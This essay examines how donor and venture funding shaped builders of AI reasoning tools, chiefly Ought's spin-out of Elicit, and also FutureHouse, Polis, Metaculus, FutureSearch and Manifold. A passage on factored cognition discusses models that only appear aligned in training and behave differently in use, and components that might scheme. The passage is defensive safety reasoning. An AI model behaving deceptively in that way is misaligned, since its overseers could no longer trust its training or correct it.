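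Whether a design is a windfall depends on the market, though, and can change. Elicit made its case when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and splitting up a task helped them produce reliable work. If a newer model can produce an equally convincing review in one run, the checkable steps become an added cost. They would remain a windfall only if buyers valued being able to check the work.

### What buyers can see

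Buyers can check only part of a tool's accuracy. Someone who clicks on a figure in a table and reads the quotation behind it can catch an invented number, but not a study that the search missed. A drug company can have its own staff repeat a review by hand and compare the results, and has good reason to, since a mistake could lead to a failed trial. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a post that collects arguments from both sides, makes a similar point about safety in general, that companies pay for it once lawsuits, fines and nervous investors make its absence expensive, much as costly data breaches created the cybersecurity industry. The market for accuracy should therefore be strongest where errors come to light and cost someone money, and weaker among users such as students, who may never find out that a figure they cited was wrong.

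Calibration is harder to see. A tool is well calibrated if the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are true about 80 percent of the time. Suppose a rival is right only 70 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. A buyer who checks twenty such claims from each should expect four errors from the calibrated tool and six from its rival. Luck could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Insurers and traders could gather enough cases to tell the tools apart, because they make many similar bets and learn the results. A ministry that faces a decision once a decade couldn't, and it may prefer the tool that sounds more confident in a short sales trial.

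Buyers can recognise an unwelcome answer at once, but they may not want to pay for it. A drug company's shareholders benefit from software that shows early that a drug probably won't work, but the manager whose project depends on the drug may be the one who decides whether to renew the subscription. Some organisations do buy criticism, for example by hiring auditors, but usually because a law or a lender requires it. Coefficient's prediction that the market will reward sycophancy looks strongest for unwelcome answers, where the windfall argument is weakest.

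The market therefore gives builders of reasoning tools good reason to get checkable facts right for professional users, but much less reason to be honest about uncertainty or to tell customers what they don't want to hear. That honesty and candor may matter more for avoiding the "unforced errors" that Finnveden worries about.

### The debate over for-profit safety organisations

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI have argued about these incentives on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most have in mind companies that test or monitor AI systems, but their arguments also apply to reasoning tools.

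Kat Woods's *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* advises founders to try starting a nonprofit first. Woods thinks donors distort a nonprofit's incentives slightly, because they usually want to improve the world too and bend the work only toward their own view of how to do it. Woods thinks customers distort a company's incentives massively, because they want their own lives to get better immediately. More money lets an organisation go faster, but that doesn't help if it is going in the wrong direction. Woods accepts starting a company as a fallback for people whose work is expensive, if the few suitable funders have turned them down.

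Dave Orr, in a comment quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, answers that customers give much faster feedback than donors, a point Manifund also makes. Woods's view is that customers' feedback shows a company whether it has solved their immediate problem, but not whether the world is safer. Both points seem right, and how much weight each deserves depends on the product. An evidence tool that researchers refuse to use has failed on any view, so its sales are informative, far more so than sales of a tool meant to help voters.

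BlueDot takes the argument further, saying that mission drift is "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was bad. A company that abandons a useless idea because nobody will buy it has learned something. But customers also decline to pay for public goods, so low revenue can't show whether an idea is useless or a public good. Before founders can conclude that they changed the mission because they learned something, they need other evidence, such as whether people use the tool when it is free and make better decisions with it.

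*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post from a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a safety company gets better feedback and makes faster progress if what customers want is close enough to what reduces extreme risks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) If the two are too far apart, the company gets "pulled sideways". The post describes monitoring of AI systems as the most promising case, because many businesses want to stop a model from leaking private data and the techniques may carry over to rarer, more dangerous failures. It also says that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

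The same test applies to an epistemic tool. Work for drug companies helps the wider mission if the methods carry over to questions governments face. Methods for extracting results from clinical trials may not carry over very well, since many policy questions have no trials to extract from.

A commenter on the Apollo post argues that many successful start-ups change direction at least once, so founders shouldn't insist on the perfect safety product from the beginning. They can build whatever sells, then return a year later with more capital and a larger team to build the product they care about. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another defender of for-profits argues that investors do less damage than people fear, because large pivots are rare once a company is operating at scale, by about its second major venture round, and smaller changes shouldn't reduce its impact much.

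These two defences are hard to reconcile. If large pivots are rare at scale, a company that grew by selling enterprise search will probably keep selling it rather than return to the public tool its founders had postponed. The rarity of late pivots protects a mission only if the mission is still intact when the company gets big.

A company can also drift without pivoting. A charity's chief technology officer, writing in the same discussion, found that prices at BetterHelp, an online therapy service, had almost doubled in five years. BetterHelp still sold therapy, but fewer people could afford it. The officer, guessing from outside the company, explained that investors push for higher prices once the number of users stops growing. The same pressure would apply to any subscription tool. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* also quotes a comment by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research that each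 decision is easy to rationalise when it comes up, but a series of them can put an organisation on a path that is hard to leave.

A critic commenting on *AI safety needs startups* claimed that safety companies have a very bad record and almost inevitably make things worse. A reply defending the essay said there are too few examples to establish a pattern. It gave Anthropic as the strongest example, describing a company that began with safety as its purpose and now clearly accelerates frontier AI, but has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The reply also estimated that spending on AI safety is roughly 1/250 of spending on capabilities, and concluded that the field should accept more risk for a chance of large benefits. Neither side counted how many companies had drifted and how many hadn't.

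Some people also worry that a safety company could do harm by succeeding. A would-be founder replying to the Apollo post feared that a "safety monitor" might in practice make AI reliable enough for more businesses to buy, and so make frontier models more profitable to develop. A participant in *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety?* reports hearing the broader claim that any AI start-up is harmful because it attracts investment to AI. The Apollo author thinks monitors have a small effect compared with the hundreds of people who work full time on advancing frontier models. That is plausible for one small company, but less reassuring if the company succeeds as Elicit hopes to and many others copy it.

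The Apollo post ends by proposing a way for founders to postpone the choice. A funder would pay for six months of exploration. The money would then become equity if the team had found a product that served both customers and safety, or a donation if it hadn't. Founders could learn what buyers will pay for before taking money from investors who expect a large exit.

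## How Elicit moved from a nonprofit laboratory to life-science customers

Elicit's funding roughly followed the order that the Apollo post recommends. Donors paid for about five years of work at the nonprofit Ought, and investors invested once the product had users. Elicit became a company in 2023, but some changes that look like effects of venture capital started earlier.

### Factored cognition

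Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford University, founded Ought in 2016. According to a tax filing that Siviq's *Ought Inc* reproduces, its mission was to scale up good reasoning. Ought wanted machine learning to help as much with thinking and reflection as with tasks that have clear short-term outcomes. Developers can train a model to write code by checking whether the code runs, which takes seconds, but they have no similarly quick way to check whether a pandemic policy is wise.

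Ought's approach was factored cognition, which splits a hard question into pieces small enough to check. Ought's *AMA*, a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, includes the example "Was this a double-blind study?" (In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment.) Software could break that question down roughly as follows:

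- Did the participants know which treatment they were getting?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs mention placebos?
    - Does this paragraph state that there was a placebo?
  - Could participants tell whether they were in the placebo group?
- Did the researchers know who was getting which treatment?

At the lowest level, a model reads one paragraph and answers one question about it. It gives a confidence level and points to the phrases that support its answer. The software combines these answers to resolve higher-level questions, and anyone who doubts the final result can look for the step that went wrong.

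The broader principle is process supervision, which means checking the steps a system takes to reach an answer rather than only the answer. Ought valued it for safety as well as accuracy. Developers often train a model end to end, adjusting all of it at once so that people rate its outputs highly. Ought argued that people can't tell from such ratings whether a model has learned the intended goal or only appears to have learned it and will behave differently in use. If a system is made of smaller models with narrow tasks, people can test each part and see how the parts fit together.

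A questioner objected that the parts might be misaligned, and that enough of them together could pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Ought replied that smaller models have less capacity for scheming, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect feedback and search for failures. It also admitted that it couldn't avoid end-to-end training altogether. Its method could therefore reduce the risk but not remove it, and how much it reduced the risk depended on how small the parts could get before the system stopped being useful.

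### Donors and the turn to a product

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was an early supporter of Ought. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* covers three grants: $525,000 in May 2018, $1 million over two years in November 2019, and $1,593,333 in January 2020. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the last grant as $1,333,333, perhaps because other donors supplied the rest.

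Open Philanthropy made the 2018 grant partly because it trusted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised it, funded Ought himself and sat on Ought's board. The grant investigator planned to ask once a year about hiring, research, implementation and testing, and whether other researchers were building on the work. He expected to favour renewal if Ought made research progress that "looks impressive to us and our technical advisors", and considered other measures less important at that stage. This standard was reasonable for a laboratory without a product, but it meant that Ought had to persuade experts rather than users.

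Other donors followed. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, Ought had received $5 million from the FTX Future Fund, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. A year later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, announced a recommended grant of $358,000 (*Ought, Inc*, 2023). The figures in the table come from ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, except the last year's, which come from Siviq.

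| Year to the end of February | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $0.81 million | $0.55 million | $0.29 million |
| 2020 | $4.75 million | $1.18 million | $3.84 million |
| 2021 | $1.78 million | $1.17 million | $4.43 million |
| 2022 | $0.80 million | $1.56 million | $3.77 million |
| 2023 | $5.06 million | $3.12 million | $5.71 million |
| 2024 | $2.16 million | $2.41 million | $1.96 million |
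| 2025 | $8.19 million | $0.04 million | $10.10 million |

Donations to Ought were uneven, covering about half of its expenses in the year to February 2022 and then growing more than sixfold the next year. The organisation, which had about ten employees, doubled its expenses in that second year to $3.1 million, including $1.1 million for information technology.

Ought's staff called their early experiments "pure alignment research", and they had trouble choosing what to test. They could try factored cognition on essays, school exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or the task was unsuitable. A product would supply real tasks and users who cared whether the reasoning was good. Ought also built Ergo, a code library for combining forecasts from models and people, but decided that a lack of good research held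 forecasters back more than a lack of forecasting software did, so it turned to research and built Elicit.

Donations made up at least 96 percent of Ought's revenue every year until February 2023, so pressure from investors or customers cannot explain its decision to build a product. Ought's donors had been told to expect such a move. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018 that Ought planned to become more empirical and application-driven, depending on what its research found. Building a product looks more like a change of method than mission drift, because the staff intended it to support the same research.

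### The question session of August 2022

By August 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. Ought said users reported saving one or two hours a week, and that the product had grown entirely by word of mouth. It was experimenting with donations from individual researchers and thought it might later sell a more commercial product, such as a way for research organisations to run Elicit on their own documents.

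The staff agreed with a questioner that payment is one of the best signs that a product is valuable, but they also wanted to keep Elicit accessible. They named journalism, think tanks and policy work as areas where factored cognition might be used after academic research, but did not mention drug companies.

The staff openly acknowledged a tension between product and research. An impressive demonstration might not yet be useful to anyone, and building the features users needed most might yield no new insight into alignment. The best way to fix a problem in the product might be to use a larger model. The staff thought combining product and research had helped both so far, but expected to have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit".

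That was a prediction about a choice the company would face repeatedly, not a promise to remain a nonprofit. It is still valuable evidence because the people who made it knew the work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. It also suggests looking for drift in cases where the company sets research aside for whatever users want next.

### The 2023 spin-out

Thirteen months later, in September 2023, Ought spun out Elicit as a public benefit corporation. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of its staff moved there. In return, the nonprofit received an equity stake. Ought's board considered the stake a good deal financially and thought the company could raise enough money to pursue the mission on a larger scale. The board did not say how the company would handle the difficulty that staff had predicted a year earlier.

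The directors who made the decision were Christiano and two other researchers, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Ought said none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, and that they had an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. These precautions matter because the people who knew the software best were joining the buyer and would have gained from a low price. But Ought's announcement includes neither the price nor the size of Ought's stake, so outsiders can't judge whether the charity received a fair return on what donors had paid for.

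The board's independence was also limited. According to the filing for the year to February 2023, Stuhlmüller was Ought's sole member, with the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on a sale of substantially all its assets. Evans succeeded him as chief executive in August 2023, but it is unclear whether Stuhlmüller still had those rights when the sale went through. Christiano had given his own money to Ought, so he had a reason to want a fair price for it.

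Elicit raised $9 million in its first round. Fifty Years, a fund that invests in science-based start-ups, led the round, and the individual investors included Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Elicit said that over 200,000 researchers used it every month, including some at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Novartis, the biotechnology company Genentech, and OpenAI.

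Drug companies were therefore using Elicit before it had any venture money. Monthly users had also grown about twentyfold since the question session, almost entirely while Elicit belonged to a nonprofit. Growing public interest in language models probably helped. Still, this early growth is poor evidence that a reasoning tool needs investors to reach a wide audience, although a nonprofit might have struggled to pay to serve the users who came later.

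Ought, the nonprofit, became almost dormant. It expected its operations to be minimal for a few years and said it might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Ought's expenses fell from $2.4 million in the year ending February 2024 to $43,510 the following year.

Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million in the year of the spin-out, although its expenses exceeded revenue by only $250,000. ProPublica's summary doesn't explain the other $3.5 million. The next year Ought reported $8.2 million in revenue, but Siviq's figures don't show the source. By February 2025 Ought had net assets of about $10.1 million, roughly as much as it had spent on all its work from March 2017 to February 2024. If much of this was shares in Elicit, Ought couldn't easily spend it.

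### From academic papers to drug companies

Elicit next raised $22 million in a Series A, usually a start-up's first large venture round, at a valuation of $100 million. The $22 million was more than twice what Ought had spent in those seven years. Spark Capital and Footwork led the round, and three of the earlier investors joined. By then Elicit had more than 400,000 monthly users, and it said it would expand beyond academic research to help organisations across industries make decisions.

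The company's reason was that AI might transform the economy as early as 2027, while institutions lacked tools for gathering evidence and reasoning under uncertainty. This is close to Ought's original concern, and it also leads to the kind of customers venture investors want. The announcement doesn't show which consideration came first, and the founders may have believed in both.

Elicit broadened its product gradually. In February 2025 it released tools that automate systematic reviews and write research reports, both of which academics could use. In July 2025 it added a database of more than 545,000 clinical trials. That December it introduced research agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Elicit offered them to paying users for work such as comparing products across regulatory filings and using press releases to map a company's competitors.

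By 2026 drug companies had become central to Elicit's marketing. Elicit's *AI for pharmaceutical research* covers a drug company's work from laboratory research to regulatory filings, market access, and marketing and sales. Terrapinn's *Elicit* lists the company as a sponsor of a congress on drug pricing and market access, and says researchers at 16 of the 20 largest life-science companies have used Elicit. But Elicit's home page in October 2026, *AI for research & decision-making*, still offered the product to universities, governments, and companies that make consumer goods, industrial materials or software.

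Elicit's 2026 essay *How AI will change Pharma R&D* explains the company's interest in the drug industry, drawing on more than 500 conversations with people at drug companies and outside advisers. The essay argues that the industry already has the data for many discoveries, but nobody has made them because no one person can connect findings from so many departments and sources. AI could make those connections, but it could also produce plausible mistakes. If a company chooses the wrong biological target for a drug, it may not find out until a mid-stage trial fails, three to five years and several hundred million dollars later. Until then, the best evidence that the company chose well is that it followed a good process.

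This is essentially Ought's argument for process supervision, applied to customers who can pay for it. The essay also gives a public-interest reason for working with drug companies. AI may make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen, and a faster drug industry could respond sooner with a vaccine or treatment. This argument justifies work on rapid responses to epidemics much better than help with pricing or sales.

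In August 2026 Elicit launched its Research Agent as a product for "high-stakes decisions". The agent combines published papers with clinical trials, patents, commercial databases and a customer's own files, and produces reports, charts and slides. Later that month Elicit added Shared Projects, which let colleagues continue each other's work and are available only to organisations on its Scale and Enterprise plans. In September it turned its Library, where users store papers, into a shared collection that a team and its AI agents can work from. An individual scholar could use most of these functions, but they are designed mainly for organisations where many people work on the same questions.

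### Has Elicit drifted?

The change is most visible in the users Elicit features. In its tax filing for the year to February 2023, Ought described Elicit as a tool to support academics and researchers. When Elicit launched the Research Agent in 2026, it featured six customers, none of whom worked at a university or in government. Four worked for drug companies, one ran a strategy consultancy and one was a patent attorney.

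These were advertisements, and a company trying to win drug companies as customers will naturally feature people from drug companies, so they don't show who uses the product most. Elicit was also still used for policy work. VDI/VDE, a German consultancy that advises governments and companies, used it in a systematic review to inform education policy. Elicit reports that its software missed only 9 of 1,511 pieces of data in that review. The "over 5 million researchers" on Elicit's home page seems to count everyone who has ever used it, so it doesn't show how many use it in a given month or whether it serves more people than before.

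The new customers also differ in what they want from evidence. In 2022 Ought distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from those who seek it to support a belief. It hoped to help the first group, and said that its initial users, professional researchers, were relatively safe because they cared about careful reasoning. A patent attorney who uses Elicit to strengthen an application and the consultant in Elicit's launch announcement, who uses it to help clients answer competitors' claims, both have a client's side to argue. They need accurate sources, since an opponent may check them, but neither has much reason to look for studies that would help the other side.

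The evidence from what Elicit chooses to optimise is more mixed. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* tests how well AI systems reason about decisions in drug development. Elicit based its 40 tasks on 26 cases in which people in the life sciences had reasoned badly. One case concerns studies in which cancer patients who received immunotherapy earlier in the day lived longer. Researchers had planned at least 13 randomised trials to follow up the finding. But patients who live near a hospital can more easily come early and can also get medical care more easily in general, which might explain their longer lives. In one analysis, moving the cut-off for "early" from 3:48 pm to 3:18 pm erased the effect.

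The grading criteria for this case include 31 risks or limitations that a good answer should identify. A system gets credit for advising the user not to move treatment to the morning based on this evidence, even though the user plans to study that change. A company that only wanted to please its customers would have little reason to build or publicise such a test.

Elicit's Research Agent scored 76.6 percent on the benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 68.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 66.3 percent. Three specialised science agents scored between 45 and 49 percent. These figures need independent confirmation because Elicit wrote the benchmark and had not published it as of August 2026. Three AI models did the grading, including Claude Opus 5, one of the systems tested. Elicit also gave its agent guidance on avoiding common families of reasoning errors, which it believes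 underlie many mistakes in drug development. This guidance may have given the agent an advantage on this test that wouldn't extend to other problems.

All the tasks come from drug development, which is consistent with paying customers deciding what Elicit measures. Elicit says these decisions are a good test of general reasoning because they are complex and have to be made with limited information. This explanation has some merit, since mistaking a correlation for a cause is as common in education or policing as in medicine, and a method that catches it could help a government ministry as much as a drug company. But a benchmark that includes no questions from ministries can't show that the method works for them, and if Elicit improves its product mainly by raising this score, governments will benefit only by chance.

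Elicit's method has changed less than its customers. In 2025 Elicit let users of its reports inspect and edit every intermediate step, and it still links claims to individual sentences in the sources. To answer the benchmark's questions, the Research Agent takes a first answer from one model, has another model criticise it, and returns the criticism for a revision. In preliminary tests without this extra process, Elicit had no lead over other systems, which is evidence that supervising a process can still improve results with 2026 models.

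But it is a looser form of supervision than Ought proposed. In the double-blind example, each small model answers a question whose answer a person could check. When a large model writes a whole answer and then revises it, much more of the reasoning is hidden, even if every sentence has a citation. The change weakens the part of Ought's safety argument that relied on small, bounded components, though it may be sensible, because newer models can do more of a task in one step and people can still check the evidence.

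Ought's alignment researchers moved to Elicit and the nonprofit stopped almost all its work, so it is hard to know how much alignment research survived the spin-out. Elicit says its product demonstrates process supervision, which should persuade users to demand transparency and other companies and AI laboratories to provide it. But Ought had planned to publish its code and findings for other researchers, while Elicit describes the software around its Research Agent's models as proprietary. Other developers can copy a visible feature such as citations, but they will have more trouble learning from a method they can't inspect.

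Job advertisements give some indication of Elicit's priorities. In one copied on ZipRecruiter, Elicit seeks a salesperson who has closed six- and seven-figure deals and spent at least four or five years selling into fields such as biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and health care. Contracts of that size are about what the company in the earlier worked example would need to satisfy its investors. Advertisements copied on hotfix.jobs include life-science sales roles and a research post developing methods for language models to reason transparently and verifiably over thousands of steps. Elicit is evidently spending money on both sales and research. The advertisements don't show how staff divide their time, and Elicit's public pages don't break down its revenue by sector or show how much work it does for users who can't pay.

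Without those figures, we can draw only a limited conclusion. Elicit has shifted its marketing and much of its product development toward organisations that can pay, especially drug companies, as its funding gives it an incentive to do. It has kept its mission and much of its commitment to reasoning that people can check, and it reaches far more people than Ought did in 2022. But that mission is broad enough to include drug companies. The shift looks larger when compared with Ought's purpose in 2018, when donors paid for research to make advanced AI safer.

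Outsiders know least about what Elicit gives up when money and mission conflict. Stella Biderman has described how EleutherAI turned down $100 million, but outsiders have no similar account of Elicit. Elicit may have refused lucrative work that would have made its product less transparent, or it may never have been offered any. Ought's stake in Elicit could eventually provide better evidence. If Elicit makes its investors rich, Ought will have money again, and its tax filings will show whether it spends that money on the alignment research it stopped doing in 2023.

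## How five other builders changed their funding or their product

Elicit moved toward drug companies after it took investors' money, but we can't tell from one case whether the money caused the move. Five other builders of epistemic tools changed their funding or their product in different ways. FutureHouse, a philanthropic laboratory, created a company much as Ought did. Polis, a tool for discussion in large groups, changed from a company to a nonprofit. Metaculus, FutureSearch and Manifold all started with forecasting and then sought income from quite different sources.

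### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse, a charity in San Francisco, in 2023 to build AI systems that would speed up fundamental science and so improve human health. FutureHouse names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its main funder. According to MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, a profile of Rodriques, the founders first planned separate tools for tasks such as literature search. They then built one agent to search papers, another to analyse data and a third to check whether anyone has already tried an idea.

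In May 2025 FutureHouse put its agents on a public platform. By November, executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about them, and users wanted higher usage limits than FutureHouse could support. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) argued that building payment systems and looking after customers was "not the right use of our philanthropic funding". Investors, they said, could provide more money for that work, and provide it faster, leaving donations for basic research that nobody else would fund. The two founders therefore launched Edison Scientific as a commercial spin-out, and some of FutureHouse's staff moved there. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since donors have little reason to subsidise software for companies that can easily pay for it.

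The founders also promised that Edison would keep a generous free tier. Six weeks later, Edison raised $70 million. Triatomic Capital led the round with an unnamed biotech investor and Spark Capital, which had also co-led Elicit's Series A. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reported a valuation of $250 million. In the announcement, *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (2025), Rodriques and White said that academics and students would keep getting 650 free credits a month indefinitely, though they couldn't promise this forever. One run of Kosmos, an agent that proposes hypotheses, gathers data and reports its findings, cost 200 credits. An academic could therefore run it three times a month for free, using an allowance that cost other users $200, according to Edison Scientific's *Get Edison*.

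The offer lasted five months. In May 2026, Rodriques (2026) announced in *Building AI-Native Biopharma* that Edison had rebuilt Kosmos for drug companies and would deploy it at one of them, Incyte. Academics would get a single grant of 2,000 credits, about three months' worth of the old allowance, and then the 10 credits a month that every free user gets, too few for one run of even the old Kosmos. Edison kept the old version on its public site for a limited time, but anyone who wanted the new one had to apply. Rodriques promised an updated free tier for academics in a few months. He didn't explain the cut, but said that access to the new version depended on capacity.

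The returns that venture investors need may explain this. Suppose Edison's investors want ten times their money, later rounds dilute them as in the earlier worked example, and a buyer pays ten times revenue. If the $250 million valuation includes the new money, Edison would have to sell for about $4.2 billion, which would require about $417 million in annual revenue. At $200 a month, that would take about 174,000 subscribers. Large contracts with drug companies look like an easier way to reach that revenue, and every free run for an academic uses computing capacity that those companies could be paying for.

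Judged by the four questions for detecting drift, Edison has moved some way from FutureHouse's purpose. The users it features are now drug companies. It tested the new Kosmos by reproducing stages of developing a cancer drug, from choosing a molecule to a mid-stage trial. Its scientists and engineers will work alongside research teams at Pfizer, another customer. When Edison launched a product for paying customers, it cut what academics got for free. Elicit's public record contains no equally clear case of the company giving something up.

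The public's loss depends partly on who can use the findings. FutureHouse set out to provide worldwide access to scientific expertise. Edison Scientific offers Pfizer "a compounding and proprietary intelligence advantage", which outsiders would not share. In June 2026 Edison Scientific also announced a partnership to create new biotechnology companies, whose discoveries will presumably belong to their owners. Patients will still benefit if this work produces better drugs, and FutureHouse has always hoped to find cures. The change is larger for a biologist at a small university, who had three free runs a month and now has to wait for a new offer.

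FutureHouse has fared better than Ought, which nearly stopped work after its own spin-out. In 2026 FutureHouse ran a fellowship for recent PhD graduates, who choose their own research questions and can use its laboratory and Edison's tools. Few customers would pay for that, so donations are funding the kind of work the founders said they should.

The two organisations remain close, however. Rodriques and White said in 2025 that they would run both for the time being, with strict controls against self-dealing, and in mid-2026 Edison Scientific still listed Rodriques as chief executive of both. If the charity wanted cheap access for academics and the company wanted to keep capacity for Pfizer, Rodriques would lead both sides of the negotiation. When the founders announced the spin-out, they didn't say whether FutureHouse received shares in Edison, as Ought did in Elicit.

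### Polis

Participants in a Polis conversation write short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike, so participants can see where they agree and disagree. Colin Megill and two co-founders built Polis after watching protesters in Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring struggle to communicate in large, decentralised movements. In a 2014 GeekWire profile, Megill called communication in large groups "really painful" and said the company was solving it. MIT Technology Review's *The Internet Doesn’t Have to Be Bad for Democracy* (2017) described Polis as a tiny, largely self-funded start-up.

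By then the company had already given its software away. Megill says it released the code in 2016 at a summit of g0v, a Taiwanese network of civic-minded programmers. In 2018 a nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project, took over the open-source work and its mission. The transition lasted until about 2020, and in June 2019 NetDem (2019) still introduced Megill as chief executive of a start-up. He later moved to the nonprofit's board.

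The Computational Democracy Project's *Open Source* argues for open code on the grounds that citizens should be able to audit the statistics that summarise their opinions, because they won't trust a system they can't inspect. Megill's account of the move to a nonprofit doesn't discuss the company's sales. A largely self-funded firm may have had little revenue to lose, so the founders may have given up less than EleutherAI did when it refused $100 million. They did give up the exclusive right to sell their software, which is hard to take back once other people have copies.

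Nearly all of Polis is public. The licence lets anyone run the software, but people who modify it and offer it over the internet must share their changes. Taiwan's government and the city of Amsterdam each run their own version. In January 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology for public benefit, listed Polis as verified.

The nonprofit has stayed small. Cause IQ, which compiles charities' tax filings, reports that the nonprofit had two employees in 2022, took in $400,169 and spent $352,784. By then, more than 250,000 people had cast over 10 million votes on its main site. Edison's $70 million would cover the nonprofit's spending at its 2022 rate for almost 200 years. Polis can reach many people on a small budget because governments can pay to run it themselves. However, two employees can't improve the software very fast.

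Polis shows little drift on any of the four questions. Its users are still mostly citizens and the institutions that consult them, and its code is open to everyone. But nonprofits, like companies, can be drawn to serving institutions. A preview of a new Polis website, online in May 2026, advertises Polis Pro, a version for governments with advanced analytics, privacy-compliance tools and dedicated support. The Computational Democracy Project also uses the site to ask for donations to keep Polis free "from classrooms to countries". The preview was unfinished, and Polis Pro may not have launched. If it does, the nonprofit will have to decide which improvements a school or village council gets for free, much as Elicit and Edison do.

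### Metaculus and FutureSearch

Metaculus changed its legal form but kept its product largely the same. Two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, started it as a central place to produce and combine predictions. Metaculus says in its *FAQ* that it hopes these will help individuals, companies and governments make better decisions. When it became a public benefit corporation in 2022, Gaia Dempsey, then its chief executive, said the new form suited its work with forecasters, nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academics. For example, Metaculus had run a forecasting tournament with the Virginia Department of Health and the University of Virginia to help officials respond to COVID-19.

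Dempsey didn't mention investors, and she described the change as formally acknowledging what Metaculus was already doing. The public forecasts continued, and in June 2024 her successor, Deger Turan, announced that Metaculus would publish its code in the third quarter. Turan expected outside programmers and forecasters to decide much of what Metaculus built. That would give users a say in the product that ordinary grant procedures don't.

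If Metaculus has drifted, its choice of subjects is where the change would be easiest to see. In 2022 Dempsey named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as its main areas and began hiring a team for AI alone. Apart from climate change, these are the main concerns of donors worried about global catastrophes, so an organisation that depended on such donors would have an incentive to choose them. But Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on similar dangers, so the interest may have come from within Metaculus. Counting questions by subject before and after each large grant would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

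Dempsey chose Lawrence Phillips to lead the AI work. The following year Phillips and Dan Schwarz, a former employee of Google and the self-driving car company Waymo, founded FutureSearch. According to FutureSearch, Tom Liptay, once Metaculus's director of forecasting, later took the same job there. A public-interest organisation can lose expertise to a venture-backed company this way without a formal spin-out, and its former staff don't owe it shares in the new company.

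FutureSearch aimed at business customers early. An older entry in Exa's company directory, *How Much Did FutureSearch Raise?*, describes a team of six that used private prediction markets and expert opinion to help companies make strategic decisions. Open Philanthropy gave it $606,600 to build a free public benchmark of how well language models forecast geopolitical events. In late 2024 FutureSearch raised about $5.8 million from investors, almost ten times as much as the grant.

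Open Philanthropy avoided some of the risk of funding a company because its grant to FutureSearch paid only for the one public good it wanted. It didn't have to trust FutureSearch to keep a broad mission for years, and it could tell more easily whether the money went to public research or to a sales team than if it had paid for the company's general costs.

FutureSearch's product has since become much broader. In March 2026 its home page, in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved, advertised AI research agents at 1 to 11 cents each and AI forecasters at 20 to 50 cents. New users got $20 of free credit, enough for 40 to 100 forecasts. TopAI.tools, a software directory, lists scoring, classification and the matching of rows in tables among the agents' tasks. Exa now describes FutureSearch as a forecasting platform that also sells research services to frontier AI laboratories.

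FutureSearch probably made this change because the market is larger. Most companies have far more tables to complete than geopolitical questions to ask, and a manager can check a matched row at once but may wait a year to learn whether a forecast was good. Matching rows is useful but has much less to do with good judgement on difficult questions. Since FutureSearch wanted business customers early on, its product seems to have drifted more than its choice of customers.

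Forecasting accuracy still seems to matter to FutureSearch. In a press release, the company claimed that in 2024 it was the first to demonstrate an autonomous AI forecaster that came out ahead in bets against people on important geopolitical questions. Simplify, a jobs site, reports that FutureSearch ranked first of 197 bots in a test called FutureEval in July 2026, though a job-board profile is weak evidence for that. If the ranking is right, a company that mainly wanted to sell routine office work has put surprising effort into predicting events. It also has a commercial reason to, since a public record of good forecasts is good advertising for its other services.

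### Manifold

Manifold raised money from both philanthropic funders and investors. *Open Thread 211*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced the site's opening and noted that the team had received one of the blog's grants. Manifold runs prediction markets on topics such as politics, technology and sport, where users trade in a play currency called mana. This lets people trade without risking their savings, but a free site needs some other income.

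Manifold then tried cash prizes. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* explains that some questions got a second market, where people traded "sweepcash". Manifold gave sweepcash to users who verified their identity or returned every day, and included it as a gift with some purchases. Users could normally withdraw only what they had won. The experiment added a commercial product without closing the free public market in mana.

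Manifold ended its sweepstakes in March 2025. In a letter to investors that month, it explained that sweepstakes had offered a legal way around American restrictions on election and sports markets. Those restrictions had since loosened, and Kalshi, an established exchange for bets on events, was better placed to benefit. Manifold gave more weight to the fact that too few people used the sweepstakes. The two currencies confused users, who thought of Manifold as a play-money site.

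In one closed market, on whether Ukraine would control any part of Crimea before the end of 2025, the most successful trader had made 3.57 in sweepcash, according to Manifold. This market may have been unusually quiet, but its question was serious and slow to resolve, the sort that Works in Progress expects gamblers to ignore.

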